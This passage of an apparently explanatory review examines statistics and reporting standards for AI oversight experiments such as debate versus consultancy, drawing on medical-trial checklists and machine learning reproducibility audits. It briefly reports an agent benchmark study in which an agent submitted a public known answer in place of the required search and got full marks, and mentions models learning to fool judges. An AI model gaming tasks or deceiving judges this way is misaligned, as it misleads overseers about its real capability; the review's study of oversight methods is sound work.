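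Even a randomised study can leave unclear how people were allocated to conditions. Carro and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to subtopics, but they also describe the conditions as separate experiments, with average pay of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. If people signed up for one condition or the other, the two groups may have differed from the start. That might be why the debate group's initial accuracy was ten points lower, though chance could also explain it. One sentence on how participants came to be in each condition would help readers judge between these explanations.

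### Sessions that share a judge

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. The standard test for two proportions gives p = 0.04, which means that if the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in a hundred.

The test assumes that the sessions are independent, but 19 people judged all of them. Eight verdicts from one careful judge contain less information than eight verdicts from eight strangers. The usual correction is the design effect:

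design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per judge, and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge. With eight sessions per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, so the 154 debates provide about as much information as 114 independent ones. If the design effect is the same in both conditions, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.35, or 1.16, and p rises from 0.04 to about 0.08.

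The assumed correlation of 0.05 is plausible. The variances in the fitted model imply correlations of about 0.06 for debates and 0.13 for consultancies, though these are on a scale that gives somewhat higher values than the correlation between right-or-wrong verdicts.

This correction is too harsh if the same people judge both formats. A careful judge then raises the scores of both debate and consultancy, and most of that effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If every judge had the same mix of debate and consultancy sessions and benefited equally from debate, using the same judges for both formats would make the comparison slightly more precise. Differences between judges in how much they gain from a second debater do not cancel.

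| How the p-value is calculated | p |
|---|---|
| All sessions independent | 0.043 |
| The same, with one fewer correct verdict in debates | 0.059 |
| Different judges for each format, design effect 1.35 | 0.08 |
| Same judges for both formats in equal shares, correlation 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Published model with judge skill and format adjustments | 0.049 |

The second row shows that with one more mistake by the debate judges, the result would not have been significant (p = 0.059), although their accuracy would still have rounded to 84%. The result is moderate evidence that debate helped in either case.

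Results can cluster by debater, question or discussion group as well as by judge. A debater who lies well affects every session they take part in, and a confusing question affects everyone who judges it. In the group discussions that Carro and colleagues ran after some of their debates, people in the same chat room influenced each other, so the team treated the room, rather than the person, as the independent unit. They counted the net change in correct answers for each room, then randomly flipped the signs of these changes many times to see how large a total could arise by chance.

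Even a small correlation between verdicts can matter when clusters are large. For their model judges, Carro and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.04 between verdicts on the same topic, and treated the verdicts as independent. But they had about 200 verdicts on ten general topics, or about 20 per topic, so the design effect could be as high as 1 + 19 × 0.04 = 1.76. For their before-and-after tests, the correlation between changes in accuracy is more relevant than the correlation between final verdicts. A report should give the number of judges, questions, stories and debaters as well as the number of sessions, because readers can't estimate a design effect without them.

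### How many sessions are enough

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. For two groups of equal size, a significance level of 5% and 80% power, the number of independent sessions needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies.

| True accuracies | Independent sessions per group | With a design effect of 1.35 |
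|---|---|---|
| 84% and 64% | 72 | 97 |
| 84% and 74% | 256 | 346 |
| 84% and 79% | 942 | 1,271 |

By this standard, 154 debates and 96 consultancies are too few. If the true accuracies were 84% and 74%, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only an unusually large gap can reach significance. Anyone repeating Michael and colleagues' experiment should probably expect a gap of less than ten points and plan for more sessions.

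A power calculation also has to match the test that the paper relies on. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that 200 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs, and they ended up with 507. But the simplest comparison, between the final scores after debate and after consultancy, involved groups of 92 and 80 people. A comparison of that size would detect a true ten-point difference only about a quarter of the time.

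Statistical power matters most when a study finds no effect. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate in two of their five model pairings. For each of the two, they calculated the smallest effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which was 3.3 points of macro-F1 in one case and 4.6 in the other. They conclude that debate gave no improvement larger than about three to five points, which is more useful than reporting only "no effect".

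Their logic experiments were much less sensitive because ARC-AGI-2 supplied only 120 puzzles. Judging from the published intervals, those tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 12 to 14 points. The measured gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points are barely above that, with intervals of about 6 to 23 points and about 6 to 26 points.

### Comparing the same questions

When the same questions go through both formats, the analysis should use the pairing. Here are invented results for 100 questions.

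| | Right after consultancy | Wrong after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right after debate | 70 | 14 |
| Wrong after debate | 4 | 12 |

On the same 100 questions, debate scores 84% and consultancy 74%. A test that ignores the pairing gives p = 0.08. McNemar's test uses only the 18 questions where the formats disagree, which split 14 to 4 in favor of debate. The probability that 18 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly is p = 0.03. The other 82 questions were answered correctly in both formats or incorrectly in both, so they don't show which format is better.

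Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap because macro-F1 isn't a simple average over questions. They drew a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, then calculated macro-F1 for both formats on the new set and recorded the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. They also kept the proposer's initial answer the same in every format, so that a lucky answer couldn't favour one of them.

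### Sessions that drop out

Pairing works only if both formats cover the same questions. Suppose judges are right on 80% of 90 easy questions and 50% of 10 hard ones in either format, so the true score is 77%. If the debates on the hard questions run too long and fail, debate scores 80% on the remaining questions, three points above its true score.

To prevent this, Elasky and colleagues compared the formats only on questions that produced valid results in all of them. They excluded fewer than 5% of the questions in each dataset, for reasons such as timeouts and answers that exceeded a provider's length limit. This makes the comparison fair, but it no longer covers the questions that caused the failures.

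Human studies usually lose more data. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed those who finished too quickly or failed an attention check, and randomly removed others to balance true and false prior beliefs. The random removals are harmless, but the attention check could bias the results because it came after people had read the debate or consultancy. If one format is more tiring to read, more people will fail the check in that format, and those who remain will be more attentive than average. Reports should therefore give the number of exclusions in each condition and for each reason, and ideally the result with everyone included.

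### Many tests, and a claim of transfer

Thirty independent tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even when there are no real effects. The Holm correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

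For the five main comparisons in Elasky and colleagues' paper, the first three Holm thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. Two of the three positive results have p-values below 0.001 and the third has a p-value of 0.003, so all three pass. But the paper contains about 30 comparisons, which the team divided into families without correcting across them. Dividing 0.05 by 30 for every test, which is stricter than Holm, would have given a threshold of 0.0017, and the result for the two Opus models would not have passed. The team's division is sensible because the five main comparisons address the paper's central question. The paper describes the families and reports the p-values, so readers who disagree with the division can apply a different correction.

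Correcting for multiple tests can also make weak evidence look like no evidence. Carro and colleagues state in their introduction that the benefit of debate transfers to other questions on the same general topic, and give p = 1.0. That figure comes from comparing the final score of the group that answered such questions, 52 right out of 89, with guessing. The uncorrected p-value is about 0.14, which is weak evidence of an effect, and the correction raised it to the maximum of 1.0.

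Their argument for transfer rests on a different test, which compared this group's final score (58.4%) with that of the people who answered the debated question (57.6%). It also gave a p-value of about 1.0, but a high p-value can't show that two scores are equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the true score on the related questions could be 13 points lower than on the debated ones. The benefit of debate on the debated questions was 16 points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and almost none.

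To support a claim of transfer, a team can decide beforehand the largest loss that would still count as success, say five points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss lies within that limit. With groups of about 90, the interval would almost never lie within a five-point limit.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. In the debate group, 19 people changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, compared with 16 and 18 in the consultancy group. Comparing the two groups' final scores gives a p-value of about 0.25, while comparing their changes gives about 0.03, before any correction. The second test favours debate partly because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues list both kinds of test among their methods, and either would be reasonable. Readers need to know which one the researchers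 considered decisive before seeing the results.

### Pooled training runs

In a training experiment, the independent unit is usually the run. A thousand answers from one trained model measure that model precisely, but they don't show whether a run with a different random seed would turn out the same way.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared three runs without a critic, which differed only in their seeds, with four runs with a critic, three with different word limits and one with a different prompt. For each run, they found the point of highest validation accuracy and collected the answers around it. They pooled the answers within each group as if they came from a single run, then simulated the plausible accuracies of each group 100,000 times. Debate had the higher accuracy in 99.87% of the simulations.

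This figure overstates the certainty, as they acknowledge, because the models answered each problem several times and answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The published intervals are about as narrow as they would be with 6,600 independent answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline. If the repeated answers had a design effect of 4, the same calculation would put debate ahead in about 93% of the simulations. However, both groups worked on problems from the same set, so some of the variation in difficulty should cancel out, as it does with shared judges.

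The calculation also ignores differences between runs. If all four debate runs beat all three baseline runs, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. Seven runs can't give stronger evidence than that unless we assume something about how much runs vary. Kenton and colleagues checked that the debate runs resembled one another and varied about as much as the baseline runs, which makes the pooling more defensible. Listing the seven peak accuracies would let readers judge the evidence themselves.

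Pooling can also hide a difference in settings. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep two-player training stable. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to discover how to fool the judge, with or without a critic. A baseline run at the lower rate would separate the effect of the critic from the effect of the learning rate.

### Preregistration

A research team chooses a measure, a test, a family of comparisons, a rule for exclusions and a time to stop collecting data. If the team makes these choices after seeing the results, it can drift towards the favourable options without intending to mislead. Preregistration guards against this because the team puts a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the data, and readers can compare the plan with the paper.

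The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Michael and colleagues collected as many sessions as their time and staff allowed, which is harmless if the results did not influence when they stopped. But when there is no real effect, a team that tests its data after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will report one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Preregistration appears to be rare in scalable oversight research. The nearest examples are the exclusion rules that Recchia and colleagues published before their first study and the comparisons between judges that Wang chose in advance. The experiments by Michael and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) do not appear to have registered plans.

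Preregistration is more common in neighbouring fields. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on experimental design, cites a randomised, preregistered study by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* that tested how reliable language models are as medical assistants for the public. Oversight experiments with human judges are similar enough to follow the same procedure.

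Registration is less convincing for experiments with only models, because a team can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. Holding back some questions or a judge model until the plan is public would be a better safeguard. Exploratory work, which is still most of oversight research, doesn't need a registered plan as long as the paper labels it as exploratory.

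Registration also leaves a record of studies that nobody finishes. The *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an experiment in which people who couldn't program decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from models that either debated or argued for one answer. The team ran two pilots with human judges and then dropped the project in that form, and we know about it only because they chose to write it up.

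## What reporting checklists changed in medical trials

Medical researchers have had thirty years to find out whether a checklist of required details makes published reports more complete. Two initiatives began standardising reports of randomised trials in 1994, and their work led in 1996 to CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Its developers revised the checklist in 2001 and 2010, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 30 items and a flow diagram. The statement opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

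For this revision, the team collected published criticism and evidence about bias, asked 317 people to rate the proposed changes, and discussed the results with 30 invited experts. The table describes the items most relevant to oversight experiments.

| Subject | What a trial report should state |
|---|---|
| Allocation | Who generated the random sequence and how, how they hid it until each patient had a treatment, and whether the staff who enrolled patients could see it |
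| Blinding | Who didn't know which treatment each patient received, and how the researchers kept it from them |
| Outcomes | For each outcome, the measurement, the form of comparison (such as change from the start), the summary (such as a median) and the time point |
| Changes | Important changes after the trial began, including any new outcomes, with reasons |
| Harms | How the researchers defined and looked for harms, and every harm in each group |
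| Delivery | What each group actually received, as opposed to what the plan called for |

Allocation concealment and blinding protect against different problems. If a doctor can see that the next patient to enrol will get the new drug, the doctor might hold back someone frail and wait for a healthier patient, so that the groups differ before treatment starts. Blinding matters after treatment starts, when a patient who knows she got the new drug may report less pain, or a doctor who knows this may record a borderline result as an improvement.

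The checklist item on how researchers looked for harms was added in 2025. Researchers who ask every patient about headaches will count more headaches than those who wait for complaints, so readers can't interpret the count without knowing the method.

### The flow diagram

A CONSORT flow diagram follows participants through enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. For each group, it gives the number of people the researchers assigned, the number who received the intended treatment and the number in the main analysis, with reasons for the losses. Here is an invented version for an oversight experiment with human judges.

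| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Judge gave up or failed an attention check | 40 | 10 |
| Sessions analysed | 160 | 190 |
| Right verdicts | 134 (84%) | 148 (78%) |
| Accuracy if half the missing verdicts had been right | 77.0% | 76.5% |

Debate would be six points ahead on accuracy, but the uneven losses might account for the whole lead. CONSORT requires the number of exclusions in each group because the total, 50 out of 400, wouldn't show that the losses were uneven.

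### Why allocation and blinding are on the list

A review of dental trials, *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, dates the first evidence of this kind on allocation concealment to 1995, a year before CONSORT. Researchers start from many meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments. Within each one, they compare the trials that had a safeguard with those that didn't, and they express the difference as a ratio of odds ratios (ROR):

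ROR = odds ratio in trials without the safeguard / odds ratio in trials with it

A lower odds ratio here means a larger benefit, so an ROR below 1 means that trials without the safeguard report larger benefits.

Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*, compared 1,346 trials in this way. Where the outcome depended on somebody's judgement, the ROR for poor or unclear concealment was 0.69. For example, if 40 of 100 untreated patients are still in pain after a month, and well-concealed trials of a drug find an odds ratio of 0.80, then 35 of 100 treated patients are still in pain. Multiplying that odds ratio by 0.69 gives 0.55, or 27 of 100, so the same drug appears to help 13 patients in every hundred instead of five.

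Later and larger analyses found smaller average effects. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, combined seven earlier datasets and still attributed most of the bias to subjective outcomes. Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, repeated the analysis on a new collection of trials and found about the same average bias, but the difference between types of outcome was no longer consistent. For poor or unclear generation of the random sequence, the ROR was 0.84 in trials that counted deaths and 0.90 in trials with subjective outcomes. This is the reverse of what one would expect, although the 0.84 estimate is imprecise.

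*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reports the main contrary result on blinding. It analysed the blinding of patients, carers and outcome assessors separately, with queries to trial authors when a paper was unclear, and found no average effect for any of the three. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 studies of this kind and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate subjective outcomes.

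| Analysis | Outcomes | ROR, concealment poor or unclear | ROR, blinding absent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Subjective | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Wood and colleagues | Objective | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Savović and colleagues, 2012 | All | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Savović and colleagues, 2017 | All | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Subjective, judged by assessors | | 1.01 |
| Wang, Parpia and colleagues | All for concealment, subjective for assessors' blinding | 0.92 | 0.69 |

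Trials that skip blinding may have other weaknesses too, so comparisons between trials can mislead in either direction. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors' ratings of the same trial's outcomes is a better test. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies that made such comparisons and found an ROR of 0.86. Moustgaard's null result is only just compatible with a bias of that size, since its 95% interval for assessors runs from 0.86 to 1.18. Unblinded assessment of subjective outcomes probably inflates results, but by less than the 2008 figures suggest.

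Much of the evidence on allocation concealment reflects incomplete reporting. In the 2017 data, reviewers rated 52% of trials as unclear on concealment and only 6% as high-risk, and the analysis combined the two groups. Some of the unclear trials may have concealed allocation properly but failed to report it. The ROR of 0.92 therefore mostly compares trials that described proper concealment with trials whose reports were unclear.

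### Endorsement

More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

Of the single items that differed significantly, allocation concealment differed most. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. If 30% of reports in other journals did so (an invented figure), about 54% would in endorsing journals. Reports in endorsing journals also explained the sample size and the random sequence more often. They described the treatment no better, perhaps because researchers do that without a checklist.

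None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract more careful researchers, and that alone could produce the pattern. Endorsement also covered anything from a supportive editorial to a compulsory checklist, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out what editors did with the checklists they received. (Three of the five authors led the development of CONSORT, which they disclose.)

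### A checklist that nobody checked

ARRIVE is the counterpart to CONSORT for animal research. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested it in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* by randomly dividing 1,689 animal studies submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. Authors in one group received an email with instructions to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where each item appeared, while those in the other went through the normal process. Nobody told the authors, editors or peer reviewers about the experiment.

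The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors who didn't know which group a paper belonged to scored them on 38 subitems.

| | Normal process | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every requirement | 0 of 340 | 0 of 332 |
| Median share of relevant subitems met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Described the animals' living conditions | 52% | 74% |
| Stated whether they assigned animals at random | 29% | 42% |
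| Reported whether assessors were blind | 19% | 19% |
| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Reporting of living conditions was the only subitem to improve significantly. Most authors returned the checklist, but the journal never compared it with the manuscript, and it let papers proceed even if authors ignored two requests. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no effect if nobody checks compliance.

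That may be slightly too harsh. Full compliance with 38 subitems was a very demanding target, and the experiment could reliably detect only large improvements in individual subitems. The rise in statements about randomisation was exploratory, and the team chose not to test it. A standard test gives p ≈ 0.001, so the checklist may well have helped there. The figures for blinding are almost identical, which is much less encouraging.

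The assessors often disagreed. Two people reading the same paper nearly always agreed on whether its title named the species, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis. An oversight checklist would need that item too, but in more concrete words, such as "state how many different people gave these verdicts".

### Switched outcomes

Outcome switching means replacing, dropping or adding outcomes after a trial begins without telling readers. The average trial in the next study had specified 12 secondary outcomes. With that many to choose from, a team that picks after seeing the results may well find one that looks significant by chance.

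Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The team compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

Of 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies between the planned and reported outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Not every discrepancy is serious, and the editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that the ones in their journal didn't affect the interpretation of the trials. Wang, Parpia and colleagues found that the effect of selective reporting on treatment estimates is still uncertain.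 But readers can't judge whether a switched outcome matters if they don't know about the switch.

Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that any reader could compare a paper with its registration. The team had found that this comparison took between one and seven hours per trial, and the journal's own editors in one case confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes.

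### Which rules changed reports

Journals enforced trial registration more strongly than the reporting checklists they endorsed. In 2005, the member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors stopped considering unregistered trials, which drove researchers to register. But editors were much firmer about requiring a registry entry than about requiring the paper to match it. Goldacre and colleagues saw little sign that outcome switching had become much rarer.

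Registration let readers see when a trial had switched outcomes. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so for the other 38 the registry was the only public source of the original plan. Preregistration would give readers of oversight experiments a similar record.

Editorial checks have a better record, though the evidence is thinner. Hair and colleagues cite studies in which ten *Nature* journals required a checklist when authors revised their papers, and reporting improved more there than in comparison journals. They also cite evidence that reports get significantly better when someone checks compliance during peer review. By contrast, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* finds that the completed checklists included with three published animal studies didn't match the papers. In some, information about the animals'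 health was marked "not relevant".

Reporting rules seem to have worked best when someone checked the report against them before approving it. This is a problem for oversight research, much of which appears as preprints, company reports and forum posts with no editor. Machine learning conferences could do the checking, and some already have their own checklists. Hair and colleagues recommend starting with a few important items, which would also make checking less work.

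### CONSORT-AI

CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds items for trials in which the treatment involves an AI system. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 such trials and found that the median report covered 90% of the items. The guideline probably isn't the main reason, since only ten of the reports mentioned using it and only three of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. Reports often left out items such as the version of the algorithm and access to the system or its code.

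A 2026 review of trials of generative AI, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, gives a less flattering picture.

| CONSORT-AI item | Share of reports that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the system | 98.6% |
| How its output contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| Access to data | 41.9% |
| Analysis of the system's errors | 36.5% |
| How people and the system interacted | 33.8% |
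| How researchers managed the quality of the input | 0% |

The two reviews don't show that reporting got worse. The second covers a different kind of system and counts partial descriptions separately, while the 90% figure is a median over whole reports, which can be high even if almost every report omits the same item.

The weak items are close to what readers of oversight experiments need most. The item on how people and the AI system interacted corresponds to the protocol, and the item on error analysis corresponds to reading the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. But CONSORT-AI was written for trials in which the AI system is the treatment. In an oversight experiment, models may also argue both sides, judge the result and supply the training labels, so the report has to give the version and settings of the model in each role.

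### Which items carry over

| CONSORT item | With human judges | With a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | Judges and sessions lost in each condition, with reasons | Questions lost to timeouts, refusals and invalid verdicts in each condition |
| Random allocation | Needed | Often unnecessary, since the judge can take every question in every condition; the order of the answers still needs randomising |
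| Concealed allocation | Needed if a person books the sessions | Little use when a script runs them all |
| Outcomes and time points | Which measure, after which round | The same, plus which point in training |
| Delivery | Actual length of the arguments, concessions, rule-breaking | The same |
| Harms | Judges who went from right to wrong | The same, plus wrong answers that training rewarded |
| Other care | Outside sources the judge consulted | Tools the judge could use |

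The checklist item on harms is easy to overlook in oversight experiments because nobody gets hurt, but an average gain can hide verdicts that the protocol made worse. A protocol that corrects 20 wrong verdicts and makes 10 correct ones wrong has the same net improvement as one that corrects 10 and makes none wrong, but a developer may strongly prefer the second.

Blinding needs the most adjustment. A judge will always know whether one adviser or two are speaking, because that difference is the treatment. Psychotherapy trials have the same difficulty. Researchers can still hide from the judge which adviser has the right answer, who wrote the arguments and, if the judge is human, what they hope to find.

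Some of the reasons for blinding don't apply to a model judge that starts each session afresh, because it has no memory of earlier sessions and no colleagues to please. Its prompt can still create an expectation, for instance if it includes a warning that a consultant may be lying but no such warning about debaters. Publishing the full prompts would let readers see this, while calling the judge "blinded" would tell them very little about it. A team could also rerun some sessions with neutral wording and report how many verdicts change.

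The medical evidence suggests that blinding matters most when assessments are subjective. Comparing a verdict with an answer key is mechanical, so it hardly matters whether the person doing it knows the condition. But people also decide which questions were too ambiguous to count, whether an advocate conceded, and whether a judge tested a claim or just repeated it. They should make those decisions without knowing the condition or the verdict. The number of speakers in a full transcript reveals the condition, so for some of these decisions a team could show its assessors single speeches or only the judge's written explanation.

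## What audits of machine learning papers found missing

Unlike a clinical trial, a machine learning experiment can sometimes be repeated by just rerunning code, so some auditors of the field have tried to repeat experiments as well as counting the details missing from papers.

In *State of the Art* (2018), Gundersen and Kjensmo checked 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, published between 2013 and 2016, for 16 details such as the hypothesis, the test data and the source code. None of the 325 empirical papers contained them all, and the average paper contained about a quarter. For many of the details, they counted only explicit statements, so a paper that made its aim obvious without calling it a goal or an objective got no credit for it. That may partly explain why they found that only 6% of papers stated a research question and 5% a hypothesis, figures Gundersen later repeated in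 an essay for the OECD.

Both of the replication studies described next cite this audit as an estimate that 26% of AI research is reproducible. The 26% is really the average share of method details that papers documented, and Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to reproduce any of the papers. (Gundersen is the first author of one of the two studies.)

### Attempts to repeat published results

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 by writing new code from the published descriptions, without looking at the original code. The attempt succeeded for 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with success. Papers that gave their hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses, such as how fast a model learns) were reproduced more often.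 Raff reproduced no paper that needed a cluster of computers. The year of publication, the venue and the presence of an appendix made no detectable difference.

Ten of the 26 features passed the usual 5% threshold. All but two of these, the number of tables and the number of equations, would still pass with a Holm correction. The strongest feature, readability, is hard to interpret. Raff measured it by how many readings a paper needed before the implementation seemed complete, and a paper that is hard to reproduce probably gets more readings.

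Raff wrote to the researchers behind 50 papers. Reproduction succeeded for 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. So the papers probably left out a lot of necessary information that their authors remembered or had on their computers. But researchers who know their results are sound may also be more willing to answer questions, and one person made all the attempts.

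In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22, using the original code wherever they could find it.

| What the original team shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
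|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Gundersen and colleagues count full and partial successes together and report a success rate of 86% for papers that shared code, against 33% for those that didn't. With so few papers, an exact test on those totals gives p ≈ 0.06. One paper counted as a partial success even though only 1 of its 68 experiments matched. If we count only full successes, the comparison is 5 of 7 against 1 of 15, and p falls to about 0.004. The case for sharing code is therefore stronger than the combined percentages suggest, at least for these older papers.

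Raff had found no significant relationship between releasing code and successful reproduction. The two results are compatible because Raff deliberately did not look at the code. He tested whether a paper's written description was enough to reproduce its results, and releasing code doesn't improve that description.

The most common problem in the 2025 study was an ambiguous description of the implementation, which affected 12 of the 22 papers. Data problems were more damaging. In five studies the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and in four the paper didn't explain how the researchers had divided the data for training and testing. None of these studies could be reproduced even in part. Untidy or incomplete code hardly affected reproducibility, as long as some code was available. An oversight paper that names QuALITY without listing the questions the researchers kept runs the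 same risk as the papers with mismatched datasets.

### Experiments with human evaluators

Language model research often relies on people to rate outputs, and these evaluations resemble oversight experiments with human judges more closely than anything in the two replication studies does. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, planned to have several laboratories repeat a set of them. They started with papers published between 2018 and 2022 in a leading conference and a leading journal.

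| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by keyword search | 177 |
| Contained a suitable evaluation that was affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Corresponding author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All the required details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

Public information alone was enough to repeat the experiments in fewer than 5% of the 116 papers. In 59 papers it was unclear how many people took part, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. Many authors who replied could not supply the missing details, most often because they had done the work at a university they had since left, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers could not share the information for business reasons.

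Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat, but found flaws or errors in five that made them doubt whether those were worth repeating. They decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run the new version, so that they could compare the two new results with each other rather than with the old one.

They dropped any study that would cost more than about $2,000 in payments to evaluators, a rule that would exclude many oversight experiments. In Khan's final test, 21 judges each completed about 45 sessions at $35 an hour. Even at five minutes per session (an invented figure), that comes to about $2,750, before any training or pilot rounds. Few teams will repeat such a study, so other researchers may have only its first report and stored files to work with.

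### Errors that a rerun repeats

Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its mistakes. One such mistake is data leakage, where a model looks better than it is because it had information it shouldn't have had, such as test examples mixed in with the training data. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than older statistical ones. Running the published code would have reproduced that advantage, but after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

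AI agents have made the problem harder to spot, because an agent can find the answer during the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. In one task, an agent had to discover an efficient network for sorting numbers. According to the task description, the best known network was public. The agent submitted that network with no sign of an independent search and received full marks.

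Shao and colleagues measure the effect as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they could make this comparison, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00. They found evidence of such shortcuts in about two-thirds of the records from one benchmark and two-thirds of the tasks in another. (These are the two benchmarks they highlight, so the figures shouldn't be taken as an average over all 15.)

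For an oversight experiment, the equivalent question is what the judge could have known or looked up. A judge model trained on the QuALITY stories doesn't have the information gap that the paper describes, and won't have one in a rerun either.

### What conference checklists changed

In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and began to expect, but not require, authors to release code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to 74.4%. Another large conference, ICML, reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to submit code, so the checklist alone doesn't explain the rise. Only 34% of reviewers said that the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper, and Pineau and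 colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers themselves.

The answers were also unreliable. Reviewers confirmed code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it, although some reviewers may have overlooked the code.

Conferences on language research adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences. Eight of ten details were reported more often than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. But the later figures are authors' own claims, and the figures barely changed over the following year. Only 46% of authors said they linked to code. If they overstated this as much as the NeurIPS authors seem to have, the true share was about 33%.

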